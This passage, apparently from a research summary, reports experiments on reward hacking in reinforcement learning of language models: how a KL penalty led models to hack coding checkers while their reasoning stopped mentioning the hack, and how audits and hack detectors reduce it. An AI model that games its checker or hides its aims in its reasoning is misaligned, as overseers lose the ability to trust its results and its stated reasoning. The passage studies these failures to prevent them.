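UK AISI followed this up in June 2026 with three seeds of Olmo 32B and one run of Qwen2.5-32B, each at β = 0 and β = 0.02. The Olmo models learned to hack both with and without the penalty, and in all three seeds the reasoning was less faithful with it. Reasoning counts as unfaithful if it doesn't match what the model then does. For Qwen, the share of unfaithful reasoning was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

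The KL penalty accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the loss, but it could still have a large effect because little else acted on the content of the reasoning. The reward depended on whether the code passed and whether the response had the right format. The hacks were simple enough to use without working them out in writing, so describing a hack didn't increase the reward. But the penalty discouraged any reasoning that the reference model would have been unlikely to write. UK AISI's main hypothesis is that this led the policy to stop describing the hacks in its reasoning.

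This resembles the earlier example of two correct solutions, where even a tiny β determines the choice between answers with equal rewards. At the optimum, the policy would describe the same fraction of its hacks as the reference model does of its own rare hacks. The theory therefore predicts unfaithful reasoning only if the reference model usually doesn't mention its hacks.

Unfaithful reasoning fell by about half when the penalty was applied only to the final code and not to the reasoning. If the penalty on reasoning tokens were the whole explanation, unfaithful reasoning should have fallen to the level of the runs with no penalty. Either something else also contributes, or results vary more between runs than they appear to.

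They also kept the full KL penalty and deducted 0.5 points whenever a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning then became almost entirely faithful, although a successful hack still earned 4 points. UK AISI is unsure whether this is wise, because a model trained to satisfy such a judge might learn to fool it.

Models that hacked with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. This held for both the model trained without a penalty and the model trained with the penalty plus the deduction. Misalignment therefore seems to be associated with faithful reasoning rather than the absence of a penalty, possibly because a model that repeatedly writes out a decision to cheat learns something more general than a model that memorises a trick.

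There are two reasons for caution. Misalignment may be harder to detect in a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its aims. The March results for Olmo 7B also don't fit the pattern. Reasoning was much less faithful at β = 0.02 than at β = 0, but the misalignment scores were similar, at 4.3% and 4.0%.

### Would this happen in production?

UK AISI doesn't know whether leading laboratories' training has the same problem. The problem would require flawed tasks, hacks that need no written reasoning, and some pressure on the reasoning text. The last condition is the hardest to establish from outside. The laboratories may not use a KL penalty, and their models may already reason more faithfully. The three flaws in the experiments were also easy to exploit, and exploiting them worked on every problem.

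The other two conditions are more plausible. Anthropic's real training environments had contained the same flaws. In tasks with known exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find the exploit without writing any reasoning.

UK AISI says DeepSeek and Kimi use this general kind of penalty. But Kimi K2's penalty has no frozen reference model, so it should pull the reasoning back towards its original style much less.

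### A stronger penalty preserves the reference model's errors

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested values of β up to 0.3 on a model so small that they could calculate the probability of every answer. The model had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers, averaged over problems.

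When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty cut that share to about 2.5%, because all the problems use the same weights. An answer that passes on one problem fails on the other 63, and each failure makes the model less likely to give that answer anywhere. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

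Raising β to 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers back to its starting level, as the formula for the optimum predicts, and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. A model that always passed the checker with the original share of wrong answers would be about 87% accurate. The remaining 5 points of lost accuracy probably come from the penalty slowing or limiting learning in general.

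The penalty looked harmful here partly because training without it was already removing the errors. Training without it can instead increase errors when all 64 problems accept the same wrong answer, as in the AISI tasks, where each hack worked everywhere. The size of the increase depended on the learning rate. The share of wrong answers rose by only 3 points on average at 10⁻³, which is within the noise, but by 60 points at 3 × 10⁻³. Li and colleagues tested the penalty only at the lower rate, where there was little hacking to prevent.

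A penalty cannot be relied on to remove hacks because it has no information about which accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this with a checker that accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, when only A is right. The rewards, samples and gradients recorded during training would be the same if only B were right, so any method that uses only this record to make B rarer would then be making the right answers rarer. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but a penalty can still help when the reference model happens to prefer the right answers.

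### Adding information about correctness

The same paper shows how much some outside information can help. It describes training Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. The prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary GRPO, the model's answers passed 99.4% of the time but were right 2.2% of the time.

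They then audited accepted answers for real correctness and used the results to push the policy away from incorrect answers. The correction is designed to avoid slowing the rise in the checker's reward. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. In a simpler simulated task, hacks increased under gradient regularisation, which had beaten the KL penalty in the experiments with a language model judge.

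Improving the checker is another option, and it matters which errors are fixed. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of the wrong answers the checker accepted. At the higher learning rate, removing the one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem left the model 38 points more accurate than removing scattered errors. At the lower rate, the difference was 8 points.

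Experiments in the Qwen3-4B programming environment compared methods for limiting hacking during training. With a perfect hack detector, deducting points for hacks kept the hacking rate at about 0%, and discarding hacked answers from the updates kept it at 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained with no flaw to exploit. None of the runs varied the KL setting, so they show what can work without relying on a reference model but not how a KL penalty would compare.

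Results with imperfect detectors varied a lot between seeds. A detector that used the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, yet penalizing the responses it flagged prevented hacking in all three runs. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy did worse, averaging a 15% hacking rate, because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. Most runs in the environment ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%. With this much variation between seeds, a single run at each value of β could easily be misleading.

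The failed run also shows why the deduction for a detected hack has to be large enough. A correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and a detected hack lost the 3 points. With 90% of hacks detected, a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest failure earned 0.5, so training still favoured hacking. Deducting 4 points would have lowered a hack's average to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest answers more severely when the detector wrongly flagged them.
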